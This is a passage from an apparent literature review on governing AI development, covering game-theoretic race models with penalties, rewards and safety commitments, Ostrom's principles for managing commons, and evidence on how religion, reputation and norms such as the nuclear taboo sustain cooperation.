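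Even with full information, developers and governments would disagree about what counts as a breach. Contributions in a public goods game can be measured exactly, but there is no agreed measure of how much caution a given model needs. A government that believes the risk is small will see a penalty for haste as an attempt to hold it back, and sometimes it will be right. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, acknowledge that a competitor might slow another developer down, for example by a cyberattack, just to get ahead. Enforcement could also punish careful developers, much as players in Athens and Muscat punished generous contributors. If regulators learn of accidents mainly from the developers themselves, fines will fall on those that report their mistakes rather than those that hide them.

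Retaliation is the most serious obstacle between great powers, because each can answer a sanction with one of its own. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, study when a threat to fight back is believable. In their game a challenger can take something worth v from a defender. If the defender yields, the challenger keeps it. If the defender fights, each side loses c. A challenger who expects the defender to fight with probability Q can expect to gain

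(1 − Q)v − Qc

by taking, which is negative once Q exceeds v/(v + c). If the prize and the cost of a fight are equal, a defender who fights more than half the time is therefore safe. But by the time the challenger has taken the prize, fighting only adds to the defender's losses. In a single encounter the threat is empty, and the challenger knows it.

A sanction has the same weakness, since it comes after the breach and hurts both sides. Berger and De Silva find that reputation can make the threat credible when defenders meet many challengers who can learn, with a little effort, how a defender last behaved. More information can weaken deterrence. If challengers know a defender's whole record, defenders settle on fighting just often enough to deter an attack. They then all look alike, so challengers stop checking and deterrence breaks down. A few governments probably would not behave like the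 large population in this model, but reputation would still matter only if they expected further encounters. A state gains nothing from a reputation for punishing if the breach gives its rival a lasting advantage, because there may be no later dispute in which that reputation could help.

The burden of punishing others may be a smaller obstacle in governing AI than it was in large groups. Sanctions on a major AI company or a powerful state also hurt the suppliers and customers of those who impose them, so each government would prefer that another act first. If only two parties matter, however, neither can wait for a third to act. Among a dozen governments, each is again tempted to wait, and a shared fund would work better than punishing each breach separately. Members could pay for inspectors and agree on penalties before any breach, and a government that stopped paying would be noticed even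 in a year without breaches. But there would be no way to force the strongest members to pay, a problem treaties have long had.

### A race with penalties, rewards and promises

*To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a model of an AI race that later work has used to test sanctions. Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize B. A developer that works safely moves at speed 1 and needs W rounds to finish. One that works unsafely moves at a higher speed s, but if it wins this way, it loses everything with probability p. Developers imitate more successful strategies, so those strategies spread.

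When the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, two safe developers who finish together each earn B/2W per round. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and each earn sB/2W, which they keep with probability 1 − p. The pair is better off working safely if

p > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation leads to a different threshold. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one wins the whole prize, worth sB/W per round, and the safe one gets nearly nothing. Averaged over one safe and one unsafe rival, safe work earns about B/4W per round. Unsafe work earns 3sB/4W, which the developer keeps with probability 1 − p. Safe work therefore prevails only if

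p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. In the dilemma zone between them, both developers would gain from safety, but unsafe work spreads.

Han, Pereira and colleagues then added developers that work safely and slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, though doing so also slows their own work. In a second version, safe developers speed up other safe developers, for example by sharing knowledge or staff.

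| Chance of losing everything | Better for the pair | What spreads without incentives | Effect of punishment | Effect of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe work | Unsafe work | Can suppress useful fast work if cheap and strong | Leaves fast work alone |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe work | Unsafe work | Reduces unsafe work | Usually helps less than punishment |
| Above 0.78 | Safe work | Safe work | Little change | Little change |

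Punishment reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. In an ordinary public goods game, punishment succeeds only if it harms the punisher much less than the target. A race is different because a developer that cuts corners benefits only by arriving first. In the extreme case, punishment stops both developers, so neither reaches the goal, and safe work can prevail throughout the dilemma zone. Copying the rival's last move, which often sustains cooperation in repeated games, made no difference in the race.

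The same force does damage when the risk is low. If punishers can slow a rival a great deal at little cost, they overtake it and win, so their strategy spreads even where both developers would have gained from moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards avoid it, but they have a free-rider problem of their own, because a safe developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that helps. Rewarders resist unsafe rivals only if

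p > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s),

where g is the speed a reward adds and h is the speed it costs the giver. With s = 1.5, g = 3 and h = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.44. Few real forms of help are likely to give the recipient twice what they cost the giver.

Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that strong penalties suit technologies with a known high risk, such as new aircraft. Whether this advice is right for AI depends on which mistake is worse, delaying useful products with needless penalties or possibly allowing a disaster by relying on weak rewards in a dangerous race.

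In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) propose a way to act without knowing the risk. Before they start, two developers can promise each other to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. If a developer promises and then cheats, its partner or an outside body such as the European Union or the United Nations penalizes it. A developer that refuses to promise may race openly without penalty.

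In the simulations, open racers prevailed when the risk was low. Developers that promised, complied and punished cheats prevailed in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that worked safely without promising prevailed at higher risk. Promises kept work fast where speed was useful and often made the dilemma zone safer than punishment alone did. They also removed much of the reward for not promising. Developers willing to promise worked safely only with partners that had also promised, so an open racer faced another racer and lost the advantage of being the only fast one.

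The arrangement still needs a penalty large enough to deter cheating. When punishment was inefficient, some developers made the promise and broke it. Others kept it but never punished those who broke it, which made them second-order free riders. An outside institution avoids that problem, but the model leaves out the cost of running one, so it doesn't explain how rival states would pay for it.

A more basic limitation is that these models include only the developers' own gains and losses. Han and colleagues partly defend this choice in their 2026 review, arguing that many of the worst harms from advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users. They also note that most race models assume a single winner and ignore whether the public trusts the product. If a disaster would also hurt outsiders, the level of risk above which safe work is better for society falls below 0.33. Some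 of what counts as over-regulation in these models would then be justified, and a developer that races and openly refuses every promise would endanger people who had no say.

The models also assume that developers respond to expected gains and losses, but people may do so only loosely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* varied a risk that resembles a sanction, though it did not test sanctions themselves. A player who won by unsafe choices could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices up to a fixed maximum. Raising that maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. In an exploratory analysis of the 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. If the heads of AI companies react to one another as these participants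 did, heavier fines alone may change little. A penalty that removes the lead a developer gained through unsafe development would also address the rival's fear of falling behind. Language models would be poor stand-ins for people in further tests, since frontier models that played the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) followed more extreme policies than humans did.

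## When do people manage a shared resource without a ruler?

Villagers who share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal need rules about how much each household may take, and then penalties for those who break them. Many scholars once doubted that villagers could make such rules themselves. In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the loss of grass. Suppose ten herders use the pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner 10 units but eats grass worth 30 units to the group. The owner bears only 3 of those 30 units and so gains 7. Every herder has the same reason to add cows, so together they ruin the pasture.

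Hardin saw only two remedies, which were for the state to control the pasture and force herders to limit their grazing, or for private owners to divide it up. According to *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999), many scholars and policymakers used this argument to justify central government control of all such resources.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on the subject, thought Hardin had confused two situations. His pasture is an open-access resource, which anyone may use without limit. Most real pastures and inshore fisheries belong to a known group that can exclude outsiders and make rules for its members. Both are common-pool resources, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. Hardin's logic holds for open access, but users of a common-pool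 resource can also change the rules, and ample evidence shows that they have.

Ostrom and colleagues compare the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia and China moved herders into permanent settlements on state collectives, and China later divided pasture among households. Mongolia let herders keep owning pasture as groups and moving their herds long distances with the seasons. About three quarters of the pasture had degraded on the Russian side and more than a third on the Chinese side, but only a tenth in Mongolia. But the three countries differ in more than ownership, and moving the herds may protect the grass regardless of who owns it.

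Irrigation in Nepal is a better test. Farmers there built canals from mud, stone and trees, and donors replaced some of them with government-owned systems of concrete and steel. Less water reached the far end of the government systems than the far end of the farmers' systems, even after researchers allowed for size, slope, differences in farmers' incomes and other sources of water. One new system, Chiregad, replaced five that farmers had run, and it never supplied water consistently to more than two villages. Its designers had concentrated on the engineering and not learned how the farmers shared water and work.

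### Eight principles and a Swiss pasture

For her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared case studies of shared resources that had lasted with others that had failed. As Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, recount, the successful groups had no particular rule in common. Ostrom instead found eight general principles that their rules tended to follow:

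1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
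6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, local groups work within larger organisations.

One of Ostrom's cases was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose residents formed an association in 1483 to regulate their summer pasture and forests. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture. A rule from 1517 forbade any villager to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed over the winter, so the hay he could grow limited how many cows he could graze there. The villagers counted the cows sent up each summer and divided the cheese according to the count. A local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce the rule even though doing so was unpopular. The owners met every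 year to discuss the rules and elect officers, and they worked on paths and huts roughly in proportion to the number of cattle they owned.

Irrigation communities in the Taos Valley of New Mexico, called acequias, adapt their rules to bad years. Cox and colleagues report that members normally receive water in proportion to their land and owe maintenance work in the same proportion, but in a drought the rule changes so that everybody gets enough to survive. Farmers water one section of land at a time, in public, so they can watch each other with almost no effort. The communities manage their daily affairs without a ruler, but they rely on a state for some of their hardest disputes. They have long taken conflicts between communities to outside courts, and some agreements more than a century old still govern how they share water.

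Ostrom and colleagues attribute the success of such rules to the mix of people who use a resource. A few may always act selfishly, but many others will limit their own use if they are confident that free riders will not exploit them. Monitoring and mild penalties give them that confidence.

### What 91 studies found

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies that bore on the principles and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but nine purely theoretical works averaged only 2.33. Critics therefore objected to the principles more on theoretical grounds than on field evidence.

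They also coded 77 individual cases. A case supports a principle if the group followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The strongest result was for monitors who answered to the users or were users themselves, with 35 cases for and 3 against. Simply having monitors distinguished success from failure less well, since 10 of the 28 failed groups with usable information had them too. Two forests in Nepal suggest why. In one, villagers hired two guards, paid them with contributions from each household and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, villagers had no say over them, and people had begun to cut too much timber by the end of the study.

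Three principles needed restating, and Cox and colleagues split each in two. They separated the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource. They separated rules' fit with local conditions from their fairness, because rules can suit local conditions and still divide the burden unfairly. They also distinguished monitoring people from monitoring the resource, since a group can catch every rule-breaker while its fish stock collapses for some other reason. Some critics also wanted looser boundaries. Herders in the Sahel, for example, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it.

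The review shows that the principles and success go together, but it is weaker evidence that the principles cause success. In one Indian study, villages with guards had forests in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble. Michael Taylor and Sara Singleton argued that Ostrom's successful groups shared a more basic feature, their members' vulnerability to one another. Other studies found that links to outside markets could weaken cooperation, partly because people who can earn a living elsewhere depend less on the shared resource. Cox and colleagues also did not test any large system that reached beyond local communities.

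### From the village to the planet

Michael McGinnis and Ostrom argued in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* that the lessons from local commons should also apply to international cooperation, because the underlying problem has the same logic at both scales. Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, examined how far this holds for global resources such as the climate and for the risks of new technologies.

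Stern identified six features of the commons that Ostrom had studied. They were local and had between tens and a few thousand users. The users knew they were drawing on the resource. They also bore the damage themselves, so those who gained from overuse had a shared interest in preventing it. They had a common culture and institutions. They could learn from experience, because the resource recovered within a human lifetime and behaved in fairly stable ways.

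Global commons lack all six. Billions of people affect the climate, mostly as a by-product of travelling or heating their homes, and much of the damage falls on other continents or later generations. The parties come from every kind of political system, and because there is only one planet, different policies cannot be tried side by side. Stern nevertheless judged that most of the principles applied, often in a changed form.

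| Ostrom's principle | Cox and colleagues: cases for and against | Stern: does it apply to global commons? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Users: 53 to 10; resource: 29 to 13 | No |
| Fitting and fair rules | Fit with conditions: 25 to 5; benefits match contributions: 20 to 2 | Possibly, for fit with conditions |
| Users help make the rules | 36 to 13 | Yes, but widened to everyone with a stake |
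| Accountable monitors | 35 to 3 | Yes, if independent of the main users |
| Graduated penalties | 25 to 11 | Yes, but authority to punish is limited |
| Cheap settlement of disputes | 32 to 10 | Yes, but the parties lack a common political system |
| Freedom to make rules | 35 to 16 | Yes, if users cannot push costs onto others |
| Nested organisation | 34 to 17 | Yes, with active help from higher levels |

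The monitoring principle changes the most in substance. In Törbel, the people who used the pasture were the same people who would suffer if it failed, so an official who answered to the users answered to everyone affected. The largest users of a global commons often know the most about the damage but have an incentive to under-report it, so Stern wanted monitors who were independent of those users and accountable to everyone affected. Local freedom to make rules also needs limits at this scale, because a government or company can make rules that benefit itself and harm others.

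Stern added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and use several kinds of institution. The first three substitute for what villagers learn by looking at their own fields. The fourth draws on tools such as corporate reputation, which can influence a multinational company even where no regulator has authority over it.

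Some theoretical work supports building from the bottom up. *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* simulates global commons that may fail altogether. Cooperation was higher when local groups could set up an institution with a minimum of agreement and vote on whether it should reward or punish, especially when the risk of failure was low. But the model treats the problem purely as one of cooperation, which may describe the climate better than AI.

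### Advanced AI on Stern's list

Advanced AI resembles a global commons in that a disaster could reach people everywhere, but its number of users is far closer to a village's. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a handful of firms and states have the computing clusters that train frontier models. Boundaries, the one principle Stern rejected for global commons, therefore become useful again, because a government could list the parties with enough compute, much as Törbel listed its households. The list would change if training became cheaper or developers published their methods. Ostrom and colleagues warn that when newcomers arrive quickly, established users may stop enforcing their own restraint or join the rush to use up what remains.

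AI developers openly discuss the danger of what they build, so they are more aware of it than most drivers are of their effect on the climate. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Still, nobody can see this danger the way a herder sees bare ground. *Governing the Commons for two decades* (Berge and van Laerhoven 2011) introduces a special journal issue in which Adam Henry and Thomas Dietz propose that people trust information more when it agrees with what they already believe. If they are right, a developer who thinks the risk is small will doubt measurements from one who thinks it is large, even if both are honest.

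The distribution of harm is a more serious problem. A disaster would hurt developers too, so they are more like herders than coal companies. But most of the victims would be outsiders, whose losses Fudenberg and Koh leave out of their model. They acknowledge that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to society. A group of developers could follow all eight of Ostrom's principles, catch every member who cheats, and still settle on a level of risk that the public would not accept.

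Culture and institutions divide the developers into blocs. Companies in one country share courts, but the United States and China share no court that could settle a dispute over AI the way New Mexico's courts settled disputes over water. It is therefore more realistic to hope for self-government among companies in one country than among all frontier developers.

The comparison with villages is least encouraging when it comes to learning. When a village ruins its pasture, the damage stays local and other villages can learn from it, but AI developers may have only a few attempts. They can still learn from small accidents, particularly if they report them to one another. Stern's advice to invest in science and plan for change applies directly, though developers in a race have little time for either.

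### Is the danger of AI really a commons?

Stern called the risks of emerging technologies common-pool hazards when they extend to people who don't use the technology. On this view, AI developers share a margin of safety. A developer that moves faster uses up some of that margin, gets the whole benefit of its speed and bears only part of the added danger, just as the herder keeps the profit from an extra cow. AI developers may also gain a great deal from being first, which herders usually do not, so they are competing in a race as well as sharing a resource.

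*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much each part matters. Its model follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if a common rule sets one pace for all of them, chosen for their joint benefit. In the high-risk version of the model, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if they race and about 4% under the common rule.

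The model then removes the contest and the shared hazard, one after the other. Because each force makes the other worse, its share of the gap in risk depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap and the shared hazard for 35%. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44% and the shared hazard's rises to 56%.

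These shares are illustrative, not measured. The model assumes that racing labs put half their compute into research, and it sets the strength of the contest to match. Impatience and the shared hazard together could not explain that speed, so the contest had to account for the rest. If labs raced less hard, the contest's share would probably be smaller. The result is still a good reason not to treat AI as an ordinary commons whose users happen to be unusually rich.

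A real fishery had the same mixture of problems. Ostrom and colleagues describe how catch limits protected North Pacific halibut for decades, but boats raced to take a large share before others did. The rush was wasteful and dangerous, and it lowered the quality of the fish. Regulators later introduced individual quotas, which gave each holder a share that nobody else could take by arriving first. A limit on the total risk from AI could fail in the same way if developers still competed for shares of it. The common rule in the model avoids this because labs that move at the same pace keep the same chance of winning. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less. Audits without a limit on speed don't slow the race in the model.

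Labs could also end the contest by sharing their results. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the coordinated pace. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab's capability, so each would face the full danger that its work added. Real publication is far from this, because labs release findings late, keep some private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

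Much of the recent work that applies Ostrom to AI has a different aim. Garrido-Merchán uses the eight principles to classify groups that pool data, computing power or models, such as data cooperatives and publicly funded European supercomputers. He argues that these groups offer a third option besides markets and state regulation, but concedes that this option is limited by free riding, the concentration of compute and "openwashing" (calling a system open while withholding much of what would make it so). Pooling would give more people access to AI and some say in how it develops, but it would not make the leading developers slow down, and wider access could even bring more developers into the race. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the principles inside companies, as rules for keeping both human staff and AI agents working toward the company's goals. That might prevent some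 accidents, but it would not stop companies from racing each other.

Using the principles to restrain AI developers raises the question of who belongs to the group. Ostrom and colleagues note that when regulators assign rights to a resource, they typically favour those who have used it consistently, while latecomers may have to pay heavily or stay out. In AI, that would protect today's leading developers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who already fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits. A small group would be easier to monitor, but its members could also more easily agree on rules that suit themselves. Stern's requirement that affected parties help make the rules is meant to prevent this, but developers have little reason to adopt it unless governments or the public insist.

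## Do shared norms and religions make strangers cooperate?

A rule needs less inspection and punishment where most people already think it is right. People learn norms from those around them from an early age. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* (Hruschka and Henrich, 2013) reviews experiments in which infants and young children use dialect and dress to tell who belongs to their own group. The children prefer to learn from members of that group, and they punish members who break its norms. In time, people can internalise a norm, meaning they follow it out of habit or conviction even when nobody would notice a breach. People who privately doubt a rule will also usually follow it if they expect their neighbours to follow it and to shun anyone who does not.

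Norms can sustain cooperation and still be harmful. In the nineteenth century, the Iban of Borneo admired men who took heads from enemy groups, because they believed a head could cure a sick member of the community or rescue a lost soul. But they considered killing a member of their own group as grave an offence as incest, and feared it would make families and rice fields barren. The same norms that kept the peace within the group rewarded killing outsiders. In the punishment experiments described earlier, sanctions likewise stabilised harmful rules as well as useful ones.

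Colonial and later state governments banned headhunting by force, and it died out. Many Iban now work for wages alongside former enemies and think of themselves as Malaysians as well as Iban. Norms about strangers can therefore change within a few generations. But in this case a stronger power imposed the change, and no such power governs the states that build AI.

### Gods who watch and punish

Religion might widen cooperation without a stronger human authority. People in a city often can't see who shirks, as neighbours in a camp can, but a person who believes that a god sees and punishes wrongdoing has a reason to behave well even when alone. The belief would also ease the second-order problem, because people who expect a god to punish wrongdoers don't have to do it themselves. According to the "Big Gods" hypothesis, groups with such beliefs cooperated on a larger scale and outcompeted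 or absorbed other groups, which spread the beliefs. Researchers call this kind of process cultural group selection.

Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues tested the psychological part of this claim with 591 people at eight sites, among them Hadza foragers in Tanzania, fishers in Brazil and townspeople in Siberia. In their game, described in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* (2016), each player sat alone with 30 coins, two cups and a two-coloured die. One cup belonged to the player, or in a second round to a believer from the same community. The other belonged to a distant stranger of the same religion. For each coin, the player silently picked a cup and rolled the die. One colour meant the coin should go into the chosen cup, and the other colour meant the opposite cup. Nobody could catch a player cheating, but an honest player would put about 15 coins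 in each cup. Players treated the distant stranger more fairly if they thought their god knew what people did and punished them for it.

Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019), in *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies*, extended the sample to 2,228 people, including the original 591. They added a simpler game in which players divided ten coins as they liked, and rounds in which one cup belonged to a member of another religion. Each player received a score from 0 to 1 based on four yes-or-no questions about whether the god watches and punishes. The table gives the estimated effect of moving from the lowest score to the highest, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

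| Who gets the coin? | Effect on | Dice game: odds multiplied by | Ten-coin game: extra coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self or distant believer | Distant believer | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.49) | 1.25 (0.25 to 2.24) |
| Local or distant believer | Distant believer | 1.22 (1.03 to 1.45) | 0.89 (0.07 to 1.70) |
| Self or outsider | Outsider | 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | 1.23 (0.08 to 2.39) |
| Distant believer or outsider | Outsider | 0.90 (0.66 to 1.24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to 0.54) |

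These effects are modest. A player who would otherwise have put 13 of 30 coins in the distant believer's cup would put in nearly 15. The results for outsiders are mostly too uncertain to show whether they received more or less, and the one apparent gain, in the ten-coin game, depended on which other factors the analysis held constant. Belief in a punishing god tended to go with more generosity to outsiders at Christian sites and less at other sites.

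People who believe in a punishing god may also differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. To test whether belief causes generosity, Lang and colleagues reminded some players of their god, for example by having them play in a temple or on a cloth printed with religious images. These players were no more generous to distant believers than players who had no reminder. Lang and colleagues suspect there was little room for improvement, because players without a reminder already divided the coins almost equally. They may be right, but the main result is still only a correlation.

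What a god commands seems to matter less than whether people believe the god is watching. Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues (2023), in *Gods are watching and so what?*, used the same 15 sites and asked people to list what angers their god. Those who listed mainly wrongs against other people, such as theft or violence, were not reliably more generous than those who listed none. This may be because the games had too little to do with what people think their gods care about.

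### Which came first, the gods or the empires?

If watchful gods helped societies grow, belief in them should have appeared before the growth. Whitehouse, François and colleagues reported the opposite order in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019). They used the Seshat databank to trace 414 societies in 30 regions and looked for the first evidence of belief in gods, or in forces such as karma, that punish people for wronging one another. Only 12 regions had enough data to compare the periods before and after this belief appeared. In those regions, social complexity rose more than five times as fast before as after. In ten of them, the belief appeared within a century of the society reaching the complexity typical of about a million people.

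Whitehouse and colleagues proposed that moralising gods helped hold existing empires together. They thought standardised rituals, which appeared on average 1,100 years before these gods, might have done more to unite large populations in the first place.

This paper, the retracted one mentioned earlier, counted gaps in the data as evidence that a society had no moralizing gods. *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) showed that 490 of the 801 observations were gaps of this kind. Most came from smaller societies, which often had no writing. In Hawaii, for example, people probably believed in gods who punished wrongdoing well before Europeans arrived, but the data dated the belief to the arrival of Europeans who could write it down.

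Conquest distorted the data too. In six of the 12 regions, the first record of moralising gods coincided with the arrival of conquerors or missionaries. The data also gave a conquered region the population of the whole empire, so the recorded populations of three regions jumped from a few thousand to about 20 million within a century, just before moralising gods seemed to appear. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance one century earlier, the result reversed.

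Their critique is convincing, but it does not show that belief in moralising gods came first. The records for the 12 regions contain only one known absence of such gods before a known presence, so they can hardly show when the belief began. When Beheim and colleagues left out the six regions affected by conquest or mission, complexity grew at about the same rate before and after the first record of the belief. The belief came first in the remaining regions only if it was some 300 years older than its first record, which Beheim and colleagues regard as a cautious estimate. Both sides also came to the dispute with a favoured theory. Several of the critics had helped to run the experiments on watchful gods, and Whitehouse had long argued for the importance of ritual.

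Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper after their own reanalysis weakened its conclusions, as Retraction Watch reported. Their corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, still found that social complexity came before moralizing gods.

*Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021) examined both whether moralising religion or social complexity came first and whether each helped to predict the other. For each region and century, it predicted the strength of moralising religion from its strength there a century earlier, its strength among neighbours and related peoples, and factors such as military technology. It did the same for social complexity. Moralising religion typically rose about 300 years after a society passed a level of complexity that corresponds to some 200,000 people, but neither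 variable helped to predict the other. Cavalry, military technology and productive farming helped to predict both, which suggests that moralising religions and large states go together because they share causes. The large statistical test mentioned earlier, which included religion among 17 possible drivers of growth, supports the same conclusion.

Turchin and colleagues still had gaps in their data. Where they knew a belief was absent at one date, they usually assumed it had been absent earlier too, unless something like a conquest had intervened. They report that the conclusion also held when they dropped the missing cases. In a later reply, they write that most of their critics broadly accepted the conclusion, though some wanted other measures before ruling the hypothesis out.

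The distinction between gods who punish moral offences and gods who don't may also be too sharp. Bendixen and colleagues cite surveys and recent fieldwork in which people in small societies commonly believe that spirits punish such offences. If so, as societies grew, people may have come to believe in gods with a wider reach rather than a new kind of god. The historical evidence gives little support to the claim that belief in such gods drove the growth of states, but the experiments suggest that this belief makes people slightly fairer to distant members of their own faith.

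### The neighbours are watching too

People may cooperate more out of concern for their reputation than out of fear of divine punishment. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, studied 501 people in 17 communities in north-western China, including Muslims, Buddhists and atheists. In one game, each player received ten yuan and decided in public how much to give to a charity, a mosque or a monastery. In villages and small towns, 70.5% of players gave everything, compared with 56.7% in cities. Almost all the villagers and townspeople had lived in the same place for more than 20 years, while nearly half of the city players had arrived within the last few years. People who took more part in religious life gave more, but those who believed more strongly in divine punishment did not.

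In a second game, players rolled a die in private and reported a number that decided how much they could keep. In this game, the size of the community made no difference, and players cheated just as much when the money would otherwise have gone to a mosque or a monastery.

Ge and colleagues conclude that people gave to protect their reputations. Their evidence is indirect, since villages differ from cities in many ways and the number of onlookers had no clear effect on donations. But small communities lost their advantage in the game where nobody could see what a player did, as one would expect if reputation mattered. Reputation has the same limit among AI developers, who do much of their work out of sight.

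### Do weaker family ties make people trust strangers?

A good reputation among neighbours is of little use with strangers who have never heard of you. In 2019 Jonathan Schulz and colleagues proposed a historical explanation for why trust in strangers varies between societies. From late antiquity onward, the Western Church banned marriage between cousins, at one time even between sixth cousins, and discouraged other customs that kept property and loyalty within a clan. As clans gave way to small families, people had to find spouses, partners and allies among non-relatives. Schulz and colleagues argue that people gradually developed norms for dealing fairly with non-relatives as a result.

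Several comparisons fit this account. Countries and European regions that had spent longer under the medieval Western Church had weaker kin ties, and people there reported trusting strangers more. Italians gave more blood in provinces where cousin marriage had been less common. United Nations diplomats, who had immunity and could not be made to pay parking fines in New York, left more fines unpaid if they came from countries with strong kin ties. Similar differences appeared among immigrants' children who had grown up in the same European country, so present-day laws and incomes cannot explain all of them.

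The causes are much less certain than the correlations. The Church did not spread at random, and the regions it reached early also differed in farming, towns and government. Neighbouring regions resemble one another for many reasons, so hundreds of regions aren't hundreds of independent tests. The measures of kinship also rely on ethnographic records of uneven quality. China had powerful lineages and one of the world's largest states for centuries, so a large state doesn't require weak clans. At most, weaker kin ties may explain part of why people in some large societies deal easily with strangers even when no official is involved.

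Hruschka and Henrich found that populations that strongly favour family also tend to strongly favour compatriots. In a sample of 186 small societies, hostility to other ethnic groups was not associated with attachment to one's own. A norm of cooperation between countries might therefore not require people to give up their national loyalties.

### Norms at the border

Those loyalties still affect how people treat foreigners. In 2021 Angelo Romano and colleagues published an experiment in which 18,411 people in 42 nations played a prisoner's dilemma with compatriots, foreigners and partners of unknown nationality. People cooperated with foreigners, but less than with compatriots. The gap was similar in size across the nations, and it remained when players made their choices in public. People may think it is right to favour compatriots, since if they were ashamed of it, the gap should have been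 smaller in public.

An earlier experiment by Nancy Buchan and colleagues (2009) suggests the size of the gap can change. They recruited people in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States, and gave each player ten tokens to keep or put into a local pot or a world pot. The experimenters doubled the local pot and divided it among four people from the same area, so each token produced two and returned half a token to the giver. They tripled the world pot and divided it among 12 people from several countries, so each token produced three but returned only a quarter of a token to the giver. People in more globalised countries and people with more international contacts gave more to the world pot. In later work on the same experiment, the team found that people who identified with the world as a whole also gave more to the world pot, even after allowing for how much they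 expected others to give.

This is encouraging, but foreign contacts may not have caused the cooperation, since people who were already open-minded may have sought them out. Unlike the builders of AI, the foreign players were not rivals. Government officials who negotiate over AI also have a duty to put their compatriots first, which ordinary players do not have.

### The bomb that nobody dropped again

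A norm between rival states has to hold even when each side fears falling behind. The best-known candidate is the norm against using nuclear weapons. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, but none has used one in war since the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to what she calls the nuclear taboo. In the early 1950s, President Eisenhower's administration still hoped to treat nuclear weapons much like any others. Tannenwald argues that American leaders increasingly came to see their use as unacceptable in itself over the following decades.

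Fear of retaliation could also explain much of the record of nuclear non-use, so the most informative cases are wars against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, although both wars ended in failure. Apart from any norm, leaders in these wars worried about losing allies, drawing in another nuclear power and setting a precedent that others might follow. The norm against using nuclear weapons probably contributed to their restraint, but nobody can say how much difference it would have made alone.

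Survey experiments suggest that public support for the norm against using nuclear weapons is weak. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. In 2017 Sagan and Valentino described a war with Iran in which the United States could either invade, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on a city and kill 100,000 civilians. Nearly 60% approved of dropping the bomb.

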